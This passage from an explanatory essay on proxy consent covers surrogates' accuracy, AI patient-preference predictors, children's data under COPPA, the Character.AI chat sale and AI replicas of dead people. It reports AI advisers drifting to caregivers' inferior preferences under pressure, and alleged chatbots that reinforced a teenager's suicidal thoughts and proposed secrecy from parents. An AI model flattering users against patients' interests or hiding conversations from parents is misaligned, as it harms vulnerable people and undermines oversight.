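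This average hides the cases where a relative matters most. The rule would get the Jehovah's Witness wrong every time, and his wife would not. It also hides a wide range of accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a review of dementia studies, lists figures from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 249 couples, wives correctly predicted what treatment their husbands would want with Alzheimer's disease 70% of the time, against 59% for husbands predicting their wives' wishes. Testing surrogates on hypothetical cases also has limits. Shalowitz and colleagues think it may overstate surrogates' accuracy, because they would reason worse under stress at a real bedside. Prince and colleagues cite a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences over time, so even a surrogate who perfectly remembered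 last year's conversation would sometimes be wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no gain from discussion or from letting patients choose their own surrogates. Bravo and colleagues object that the failed trials tested weak interventions, such as a single session filling in a form together. They point to a trial with 171 pairs in which two sessions with a trained nurse brought accuracy to 84.5%, against 58% or less in the other groups. But a 2016 report from Bravo's own group, on planning for research, then found no improvement in proxies' predictions. It seems that one conversation achieves very little and that several guided ones might work, although few families will ever have them.

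### Software that predicts what a patient would want

If a crude rule can predict a patient's choices as well as a spouse can, a better rule might do more good. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical illnesses, correlate the answers with traits such as age, sex, religion and education, and use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Rid and Wendler suggested that doctors and families might use the estimate as a starting point for discussion, as a default that the surrogate could override by objecting, or as a default that only compelling reasons could displace.

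Critics disliked the idea of deciding a woman's treatment by what other women of her age and schooling prefer. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor that would learn from the patient herself. The developer would start with a general large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. The developer would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection, here the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and perhaps her recorded conversations with doctors. The collection could also include answers she gave, while competent, to questions about imagined illnesses, or her choices in a game that forced trade-offs between, say, a longer life and a clearer head. The developer could give medically relevant material more weight than her shopping history by repeating it more often in training.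 Her family or doctors could then ask the model about the decision at hand, how far she would want her family involved, and how sure she would be.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. Others have tried parts of the idea.

Starke and colleagues published what they call the first machine-learning predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European study of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best of their three models was 70.6% accurate, and all three, including one that used only demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' own partners. This is good evidence that software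 can match or beat a partner on one yes-or-no question. It is weaker evidence for the personalised proposal, because the models learned from survey answers, not from anyone's letters.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 language model, 28 choices made by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients, whose data they had generated from real patients' responses. The model then correctly predicted 70.5% of their next 20 choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, also by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes such results as coming from people with similar preferences and leaves open whether the models can handle people who differ. This gap is serious because the reason to personalise is that some patients differ from the average.

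*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's choices about who should receive a donated kidney after seeing 20 of that person's other choices. The results were more discouraging, as the examples improved the predictions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided. The examples evidently contained useful information that the language models failed to extract from a prompt. Fine-tuning may work better.

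*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable figure. Its 15 participants trained an AI agent to be their proxy in planning future care, and agreed with it 86.7% of the time. But people can easily come to agree with an answer they are shown, an advantage surrogates lack when patients don't see their guesses.

A predictor that relatives question in conversation may also drift towards the answer they hope to hear. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) reports a test of AI advisers on 112 eldercare cases. When a caregiver voiced a preference for an inferior option, the advisers had switched by the fifth turn in 44.7% of cases, compared with 15.2% when the caregiver stayed neutral. The advisers switched about as often when patients voiced inferior preferences. These were general advisers, not predictors, but a "digital twin" that drifted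 in this way would be worse than useless, because a daughter consulting it would take its answer for her mother's.

The training data may also be incomplete or skewed. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often underdocument the preferences of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor that learned this pattern accurately could still reproduce the results of bad treatment.

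It isn't obvious what such software should predict. On a BMJ blog, members of a group that set out to build a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital recall getting stuck on whether to train it on the orders patients would have wanted or the orders they had, which are the only ones in the files.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a more general argument. If the patient left relevant evidence of her wishes, her family and doctors can consult it directly, and if she left none, fine-tuning a model on her unrelated emails won't supply it. An example from Earp and colleagues partly supports this. They imagine a model whose output mentions an email John once sent a friend, whose father he had seen unable to speak after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The email itself should persuade John's doctors, and a good search tool would have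 found it. But few families have time to read thirty years of correspondence during a relative's week in intensive care, so finding the email would help them.

### Whether accurate prediction gives standing

Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it, reasoning that because surrogates had the responsibility, they should also have the authority. Some feared that hospitals would use the software to deny expensive care. Others saw no need for it because they said they already knew what the patient wanted, but confidence is a poor guide here. Surrogates in Bryant and colleagues' study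 rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on the choice where they matched the patient 49% of the time.

The interviews cover a small convenience sample from city hospitals, but they show a real conflict. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred the more accurate method, even if it caused their families more stress. Patients also differ about whether they want relatives to decide at all. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pools four studies and estimates that about 54% do. The confidence interval runs from 17% to 90% because one study found only 2%.

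Accuracy alone cannot settle who has the authority to decide for a patient. A pharmacy chain that could predict its customers' treatment choices 95% of the time would still have no authority to consent to a customer's surgery, even if his wife could predict his choices only 60% of the time. In Shalowitz and colleagues' review, agents whom patients had appointed predicted the patients' choices no better than relatives designated by law. Appointment still matters, because the patient chose who would answer for her.

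A predictor's accuracy affects how a surrogate ought to use her authority. If her job is to decide as the patient would have decided, she can't ignore strong evidence of what he would have chosen. She should give a reason for departing from it, and "I knew him and he was different" may be an excellent one. On this view, a predictor's output should count as advice. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues similarly describe a tool that informs surrogates and clinicians and, in most contexts, does not work alone.

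The hardest case is a patient with no legally authorised surrogate. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to let an "autonomy algorithm" decide for such patients. Algorithmic predictions of patients' wishes would be most useful here, since doctors guess those wishes even less accurately than relatives do. But a doctor or a court can use the prediction and still make the decision, so that someone can be questioned about it and held to account.

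A prediction of a patient's wishes carries much more weight if she chose in advance to rely on it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that advance directives could ask whether people would rather have a surrogate or a statistical prediction decide for them. Earp and colleagues pass on a neater idea from two of their critics, that a model could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while she still has capacity. The directive is then her own decision, so the accuracy of the draft no longer matters much. This looks like the best use of the technology, and it fits Funer and Hempeler's argument that developers should work at least as hard on helping people write directives as on predicting what they would have written.

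If the patient gave no earlier permission, Earp and colleagues would let the surrogate consent to training the personalised predictor on the patient's private data. This is awkwardly circular, because the surrogate would decide whether to open emails that might prove the surrogate wrong. The emails may well also contain things the patient would not have shown her husband for any medical benefit.

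### Supported decision-making

The discussion so far assumes that an adult without capacity needs someone to decide for her. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and obliges states to provide the support they may need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

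A man with an intellectual disability who needs an operation might choose his brother as a supporter. The brother explains the options in plain words, comes to the appointment and helps him tell the surgeon what he wants. The man then gives or refuses consent himself. His brother cannot do either for him, as a surrogate could. Texas passed a law recognising agreements of this kind in 2015.

In its first General Comment (2014), the committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. It also rejected tests of mental capacity as grounds for taking away someone's legal capacity. Australia and Canada had already declared that they understood the convention to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances, subject to safeguards.

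No amount of support will enable a patient in a coma to decide. Where nobody can determine a person's will after significant efforts, the committee says the "best interpretation of will and preferences" should replace best interests. That standard is close to substituted judgment, so the evidence about surrogates' accuracy applies to it in full. The committee's approach differs from guardianship mainly for the many people who can express a will but would fail a capacity test. Guardianship law often lets someone overrule them, but Article 12, as the committee reads it, does not. The committee also favours advance planning, so its approach doesn't settle what to do about Margo, whose directive conflicts with her present enjoyment.

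Support also has a weakness, because a supporter can steer the person's decision. A guardian's signature shows who decided, but a domineering brother can produce a consent that looks entirely like the patient's. Article 12 therefore requires safeguards against undue influence, though a clinic with ten-minute appointments will struggle to apply them. Abolishing guardianship has not entirely removed the need for proxies either. Colombia abolished it for adults in 2019, but its judges can still authorise someone to represent a person who has no means of expressing a will.

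## What may a parent agree to for a child?

Parents mostly decide by a child's best interests, because a young child hasn't yet formed values for them to follow. An adult who loses capacity has usually left some sign of what she valued, which a surrogate can try to follow. Parents' power also ends when the child grows up, and the child may then dislike what they agreed to. In the United States, the limits on what parents may agree to are much tighter for medical research than for children's data online.

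### Permission and assent in research

In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects called a parent's agreement to a child's participation "permission" and reserved "consent" for what people agree to for themselves. It called a child's own agreement "assent", to distinguish it from legally valid consent, and recommended that researchers require it from the age of seven.

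The wording reflects a real difference. A competent adult may volunteer for a painful experiment that won't benefit him, because he will bear the pain himself. A father who volunteers his daughter won't feel the pain, which is a good reason for someone else to limit what he can permit. In 1983 the US government adopted such limits for research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. The rules are in Subpart D of Part 46 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017). They require an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, to place each study in one of four categories.

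| Study | What must be true before parents can permit it | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | The researchers will ask for permission and assent | One parent can be enough |
| More risk, but a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, no direct benefit | The study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition, through procedures like those the child already knows | Both parents |
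| Anything else | The study addresses a serious problem in children's health or welfare, and the head of HHS approves it after expert and public review | Both parents |

One parent's consent is enough in any category if the other parent is dead, unknown, incompetent or unreachable, or has no legal responsibility for the child. Minimal risk means that harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than in daily life or a routine check-up. The commission put most questionnaires and simple blood tests in this category, but not studies that gather potentially harmful information without adequate confidentiality or that share information with people who may use it against the child.

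A parent who strictly followed the child's best interests could never permit a blood test that helps only future patients. The rules let parents permit one, but only if the risk is small, much as parents may ask a child to accept small burdens for the sake of others in everyday life. Above that level of risk, a parent's consent alone is not enough for the study to go ahead.

A study may also need the child's assent. The rules define assent as active agreement, so a child who merely goes along has not assented. The board decides which children are capable of assenting, and the rules set no minimum age. HHS tells boards that where they require assent, a child's refusal overrides the parents' permission. The main exception is for a treatment that could matter to the child's health and is available only in the study, such as an experimental cancer drug.

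Parents can also be the wrong people to ask. The commission's examples were research on contraception or drug abuse, and research on children whose parents abuse or neglect them. In such cases, boards may waive parental permission if they substitute another protection, such as an independent advocate.

### Children's data and AI training

No review board vets a chatbot company's plans for its users' messages. The main federal law on children's online data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, enforces it through a rule. The rule covers online services that are directed to children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting such children's data. Operators must notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent" before they collect, use or disclose a child's personal information.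 The parent may later have the information deleted and stop further collection.

COPPA calls a parent's agreement "consent," a word the research commission avoided, and the law is also looser than the commission's recommendations. It limits how much data a service may require for a child to take part, but it neither limits the risk a parent may accept nor requires anyone to ask the child.

The FTC's amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which most companies had to follow by 22 April 2026, requires a company to get a parent's separate consent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. To run, a video game may have to pass a player's details to the console maker, and the FTC accepts such disclosures as integral. It does not accept disclosures for money, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop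 artificial intelligence technologies". A parent can therefore agree to the game and refuse these other disclosures, and the company may not exclude the child because of the refusal.

This rule on AI training covers only disclosure. A toy maker that sends children's recordings to an outside AI laboratory needs the separate consent. A company that trains its own model on the recordings seems to need only the general consent to collection and use, as long as its notice to parents covers training. The recordings are used to train a model either way, so the distinction mostly benefits companies large enough to build their own.

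The amendments also forbid companies to keep children's data indefinitely and require them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. But Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025), a legal commentary, points out that the FTC did not explain how this duty applies to training data. The FTC also did not address what a company must do when a parent withdraws consent after training.

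COPPA covers only information that a service collects online *from* a child. If a father posts ten years of videos of his daughter and then licenses them to an AI developer, COPPA does not protect her, because he supplied the videos. This is so even though he has a financial interest in agreeing. For certain risky studies on children in state care, the research rules require an advocate with no ties to the researchers or the guardian organisation, but COPPA has no similar requirement when a parent sells a child's data.

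COPPA also covers only children under 13. A researcher who wants to study a 15-year-old normally needs her parents' permission and her own assent, but COPPA does not require a chatbot company to get anything from her parents. Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026) reports that Congress was still debating a bill to cover teenagers as of August 2026. Some states have gone further. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI* describes a Texas law that bars digital services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission.

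### When a school stands in for parents

A teacher can't easily run an online lesson if some families haven't returned a consent form. The FTC has therefore accepted since 1999 that a school may act as the parents' agent. If a company tells the school what data it will collect and how it will use the data, and the school agrees, the company may presume that the school has the parents' consent. This applies only if the company uses the data for education and no other commercial purpose.

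Edmodo, which ran online classrooms, collected pupils' names, birth dates and phone numbers and used pupils' data to serve advertisements. Its terms told schools that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, though it had not given them the information they needed to do so. The FTC argued that schools could not authorise collection for advertising and that Edmodo needed parents' consent. The 2023 settlement included a $6 million penalty, suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay, and required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had developed from children's data without proper permission.

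By the same reasoning, a school could let an AI tutor store pupils' essays to mark them, but could not let the tutor's maker use them to train a general writing assistant for offices. Training a better version of the same tutor is harder to judge, since it helps pupils but also improves the company's product.

The limit on purpose is important because a school consents on behalf of parents, who are themselves consenting for a child. The school may never have asked the parents, since the company may presume that it did. The school also has its own reason to agree, because a free product that makes money from data saves it money. In 2024 the FTC proposed writing the school exception into the COPPA rule, but it dropped the proposal for the time being to avoid a clash with the Department of Education's planned changes to its student-records rules. The exception therefore still rests on guidance.

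### Parental controls and what a teenager confides

A parent gives permission to collect data once, but a teenager may talk to a chatbot every night for a year. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, offered "parental insights" that showed parents a child's average daily time on the service, the characters the child used most and the time spent with each, according to CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company for Violating Privacy and Consumer Protection*. Parents could not see the conversations themselves.

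A report of how much time a child spends with a chatbot may not be enough. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother's lawsuit, since settled, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. A time report might have worried a parent, but it would not have revealed what the lawsuit alleged. Officials complained in a letter to AI companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, that chatbots had "proposed secrecy from parents" to users with child accounts.

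Letting parents read all of a child's conversations with a chatbot seems right for a nine-year-old but could harm a 16-year-old, because some of what she confides may be about her parents. If she says that her stepfather hits her, and he holds the parent account, full access puts her in danger.

Researchers face a milder form of this problem with surveys. WCG's *Should Parents Be Allowed to View Their Child's Survey Responses* describes one approach, in which a teenager who won't let her parents see her answers doesn't take part. This is honest, because nobody is misled about who will read their answers. But the survey loses the teenagers with the most to hide, and a chatbot with the same policy would probably drive them to one with no controls.

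A parent's authority to decide whether a child uses a service, and for how long, doesn't have to include a right to read every message. For older teenagers, it would be better to keep chats private by default, alert an adult to signs of serious danger, and tell the teenager beforehand what would trigger an alert. When a conversation suggests that the parent is the danger, a company could borrow the research boards' practice of substituting someone else, perhaps a school counsellor or a helpline. Software will misjudge some conversations, and a false alarm could do serious harm, for example by exposing a boy's sexuality to a hostile family. That is a reason to reserve alerts for threats to life and safety and to have a person check them first.

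Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chats for under-18s, according to the Kentucky Attorney General, who has sued the company. The change took the choice away from parents, but the company still held the conversations that had already taken place.

### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, along with its users' chats. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The first bidder, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, and that the promises about users' privacy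 would end when the sale closed.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Users had written about self-harm and eating disorders, often to characters posing as therapists or doctors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

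The attorneys general could object, and a privacy ombudsman appointed during the case could advise the court, but none of them could consent or refuse on any user's behalf.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In its statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will be transferred. The court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

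Leaving out minors' data is a real concession, but it has gaps. The company can only exclude accounts it knows or believes belong to minors, and Kentucky alleges that the company had no effective way of checking ages. The data of a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 may therefore go to the buyer. Under the statement's wording, chats that a 19-year-old wrote when she was 16 may also go to the buyer, because she is no longer an under-18 user.

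The buyer is also getting the AI models, and deleting a child's chats does not undo any training on them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, writes that the company trains its models on users' conversations, and cites a 2022 FTC order requiring WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built on data from children under 13. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good, the court could at least find out which models were trained on children's data.

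### What a parent's permission covers after a sale

There is a decent case for letting a parent's permission pass to a company that buys the service. The child keeps using the same service with the same characters, and many parents would never answer a second request for consent. The buyer might also argue that it becomes the operator under COPPA once it runs the service, so no disclosure to a third party has occurred.

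But a parent who said yes relied on particular promises, such as deletion on request. The permission should therefore survive a sale only if the buyer runs the same service and binds itself to the same promises. It would have lapsed under the terms that the attorneys general attacked. The buyer would then have to ask again and treat silence as refusal, much as the company now says it will do by leaving out minors' data.

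The parents of many of Character.AI's young users may never have given permission that could be passed on. Kentucky alleges that the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13. Federal privacy law did not require the company to ask the parents of older children. Any older children who agreed did so by accepting the terms themselves, which in research terms is assent without parental permission.

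### What the grown child may undo

HHS advises that a parent's permission and a child's assent to research do not together equal an adult's informed consent. Researchers must therefore ask participants for their own consent once they come of age, even if the researchers are only continuing to analyse data that can identify them. A review board may waive this requirement.

COPPA gives the parent the right to demand deletion but gives the child no matching right when she grows up. A chatbot company could easily adopt the research practice, since it usually has a user's stated birth date and a way to message her. The company would ask her at 18 whether to keep her childhood chats, and would delete them if she didn't reply.

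It is harder to decide whether the company must delete a model trained on her chats. If her parents validly permitted the training, the company did nothing wrong at the time, and one person changing her mind seems a weak reason to destroy a model built from thousands of people's data. If nobody gave valid permission, the FTC's orders against Edmodo and Kurbo offer a precedent for deleting the model. Jones adds that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model, a risk that European regulators have also raised. If that is possible for her chats, the company still holds data that identify her, and by the reasoning HHS applies to stored samples, it would have to ask for her consent.

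A child may be unable to undo training on her data, so parents should have less power to agree to it. Using her intimate chats to train a general-purpose model does not directly benefit her, and it creates a risk of exposure that the 1977 commission would probably have considered more than minimal. Under the research rules, a parent could not ordinarily permit such a study. A developer that wants these chats could wait until the child is an adult and ask her.

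## Who can agree to an AI copy of a dead person?

Unlike a child whose parents gave away too much, a dead person can never object later to a digital replica, and whoever agreed to it will never learn whether that person would have minded. A relative named on a hospital form to make a patient's decisions generally loses that power when the patient dies. Anyone who agrees afterwards needs some other authority, which in practice is nearly always inheritance. Whether an heir owes the dead person anything depends partly on whether the dead can be wronged.

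### Whether the dead can be wronged

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because good and bad consist in what we feel, and the dead, who no longer exist, feel nothing. On his view, an advert starring an AI copy of a dead actress may distress her relatives and mislead viewers, but it can't be bad for her.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg rejected the first step. He thought that people have an interest in something when they have a stake in how it turns out, and that setting that interest back harms them whether or not they feel it. Slander among people a man will never meet damages his reputation even if he never hears of it. People also have stakes in things that continue after they die, such as their good name, so on Feinberg's account they can still be harmed after death.

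It is less clear who suffers the harm, since the person no longer exists. George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the living person she once was, and Feinberg adopted this view. Later events don't alter her life, but they do make something true of it. In Pitcher's example, if the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Likewise, if someone makes an AI copy of a woman who spent fifty years avoiding cameras, it may have been true all that time that her efforts were going to fail.

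An Epicurean can accept that such facts exist but deny that they are misfortunes. For example, being the second-to-last president did Reagan no harm in 1984. The philosopher Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that the dead cannot be harmed or wronged, and that we have other reasons to honour wills, such as the claims of the heirs.

Anyone who thinks a man is worse off for being deceived all his life, even if he dies happy and ignorant, will find it hard to accept Epicurus's view that nothing after death can harm a person. But even an Epicurean has a good reason to enforce recorded wishes. Living people care what happens after they die, and signing a document that refuses a replica can reassure them only if others generally obey such documents. This reason gives much less support to unrecorded wishes, which Feinberg would also protect. Most dead people's wishes about AI are unrecorded, because most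 of them died before AI replicas existed.

### Owner or trustee

An heir may own a dead man's likeness outright, as a daughter owns letters she inherited from her father. She may then license his face to a company he despised, sell the rights to a stranger, or refuse everyone out of spite. Alternatively, she may control his likeness as a trustee of his wishes. She would then have to use substituted judgment, deciding as he would have decided, as a surrogate does, and be able to explain how each licence fits what he valued.

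The trustee model is hard to enforce. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who betrays them, but a dead person can't, and the relatives who could sue on their behalf often share the fee. People can partly solve this by restricting the use of their likeness before they die. Robin Williams, the American actor who died in 2014, left the rights in his likeness to a charitable foundation and barred anyone from exploiting them for 25 years, according to a trust document that The Hollywood Reporter described in 2015.

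### What the statutes protect

American statutes mostly treat heirs as owners. The table compares three state laws with the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas.

| Law | Whose replica it covers | Who can agree after death | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 amendment | Performers who lived in New York at death and whose likeness had commercial value | Heirs or executors | 40 years |
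| California, AB 1836 (2024) | People whose likeness had commercial value | Heirs or whoever acquired the rights | 70 years |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (2024) | Anyone | Heirs, executors or whoever acquired the rights | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Anyone | Heirs, executors or whoever acquired the rights | 10 years, then up to 70 if the holder shows active public use |

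New York's amendment took effect on 11 December 2025. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) explains that an unauthorised user owes the heirs $2,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, and may also owe punitive damages. The older statute covered only commercial exploitation, but Bigman's *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* points out that the amendment drops that condition for digital replicas of performers in films, recordings and live music. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* states that users are liable only if they knew the use was unauthorised.

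California's AB 1836 also extended the heirs' control from advertising and merchandise to films and recordings. California and New York both exempt satire, criticism and much biographical work. New York also lets a film-maker portray a dead performer "as themself", with some fictionalization, without anyone's consent. California has no such exception, and Bigman adds that California doesn't protect a documentary if its replica gives the false impression that it is an authentic recording.

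None of these laws makes an heir consider what the dead person wanted. Two of them give her a reason to go against those wishes, because the right lasts longer if she uses it. The text of the NO FAKES Act on GovInfo gives the holder ten years, and more only if she can demonstrate "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness. A family that respected a recluse's wishes by licensing nothing could therefore lose its power to refuse.

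The bill also lets heirs transfer the right outright, which the person herself could not do. In the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, a living person can license the right but cannot assign it, even through bankruptcy. A young singer could not permanently sign away the rights to her voice, for example, but after her death her nephews could sell them to an investment fund.

Ownership does have practical advantages, since a film-maker knows whom to ask and someone has a reason to pursue fakes. If heirs were instead trustees bound by the dead person's vague wishes, any relative could challenge a licence by claiming that the person would have objected. The law could keep most of this certainty by enforcing written instructions and leaving heirs free to decide where there are none, which would also satisfy an Epicurean, though not Feinberg.

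A Senate committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, but the House had not yet taken up its companion bill (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). This appears to be the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn sponsors.

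If the federal NO FAKES Act passes, it will not override state replica laws that already existed on 2 January 2025. Donaldson names Tennessee's ELVIS Act as one of these. California's AB 1836 took effect a day before that date, but New York's amendment came eleven months after it, so the federal law might well override the parts the amendment added.

### Sora and the King estate

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Living people could decide whether others might put them in videos, but users could depict dead people by default. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stumbling through a speech and the physicist Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*. Zelda Williams, Robin Williams's daughter, begged people to stop sending her videos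 of him and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". She was appealing to his wishes, as a trustee would, and his trust document gives her argument some support.

OpenAI told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that the estates of people who had died recently could ask to have them excluded. It did not define "recently". Martin Luther King Jr. had been dead for 57 years, but on 16 October OpenAI paused depictions of him at the request of his estate's company, King, Inc., while it strengthened its safeguards. His daughter Bernice King had complained of "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. OpenAI now invited any estate to opt out, but the A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr* reported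 that there was no formal process for doing so.

Free speech is a serious reason not to give estates a veto over every portrayal, since they could use it against satirists and unfriendly biographers. But an opt-out doesn't solve this problem, because any estate that knows about the app and has someone to write an opt-out letter can still block respectful and satirical videos alike. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objects that the opt-out left families to scour the internet for abuses. Few grieving families had heard of the rule, so their silence could hardly count as consent.

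OpenAI shut Sora down on 26 April 2026. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave users instructions for exporting their videos and 24 September as the date when outside developers would lose access to the model, but it did not mention estates. A family that had opted out had done so only for Sora, which no longer existed, and had to start again with every other company that makes video software.

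### Greta Garbo sells bearings

On 30 September 2026, SKF, a Swedish maker of bearings, released a 99-second advert starring an AI version of Greta Garbo. Garbo, one of Hollywood's biggest stars in the 1930s, made her last film in 1941 and died in New York in 1990. She spent most of the years in between refusing interviews, dodging photographers and using a false name at hotels, according to SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026).

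SKF asked Greta Garbo's estate and family before recreating her with AI, and made the advert with them, according to Reuters' *Swedish ball-bearing ad revives Greta Garbo with US, Chinese AI* (2026). Because the old footage was under copyright, SKF built her face from written descriptions, using image and video generators from Google and two Chinese companies. A human actor supplied the pacing. The only archival material was her voice from one of her early films, which SKF got permission to use. The Guardian's critic Peter Bradshaw pointed out that avoiding the footage let SKF deal with relatives, who might be more amenable than a film studio.

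It is unclear whether Greta Garbo would have agreed. As a teenager she appeared in a film promoting Swedish industry, including SKF, and after leaving the screen in 1941 she shot tests in 1949 for a comeback that failed for lack of money. But she cared a great deal about who got access to her. The advert closes with her most famous line, "I want to be alone", which she spoke as a character in *Grand Hotel*. According to SmarterArticles, she insisted in a 1955 magazine profile that she herself had said "I want to be let alone", and that there was "all the difference".

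Garbo's great-nephew Craig Reisfield, one of three relatives who manage her legacy, told the Guardian that he was "totally impressed" and found the result touching. Both remarks are about how lifelike the copy was, which matters to someone who misses her but isn't evidence of what she wanted. He also would not rule out a film role for the copy, though it says in the advert that it is "back for my last". Garbo chose his mother, her niece, to inherit her estate, so the power to speak for her has already passed on once, much as Wrigley feared would happen with appointed proxies.

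Garbo's family may have a weaker legal position than its role suggests. New York's original statute on the use of dead people's likenesses, passed in 2020, covered only people who died after it took effect in 2021, so it probably does not cover Garbo. At least in New York, SKF may therefore have needed the family's approval more to protect its reputation than to defend itself in court.

Garbo's relatives did nothing odd if they are treated as owners of her likeness. If they are treated as trustees, they could make a decent case for this one advert, given the old connection with SKF, but not for an open-ended career for her AI copy. Their guess about what she would have wanted is also harder to check than a hospital surrogate's, because nobody ever asked Garbo a comparable question.

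### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother addressed the judge in words she had written. The figure described itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

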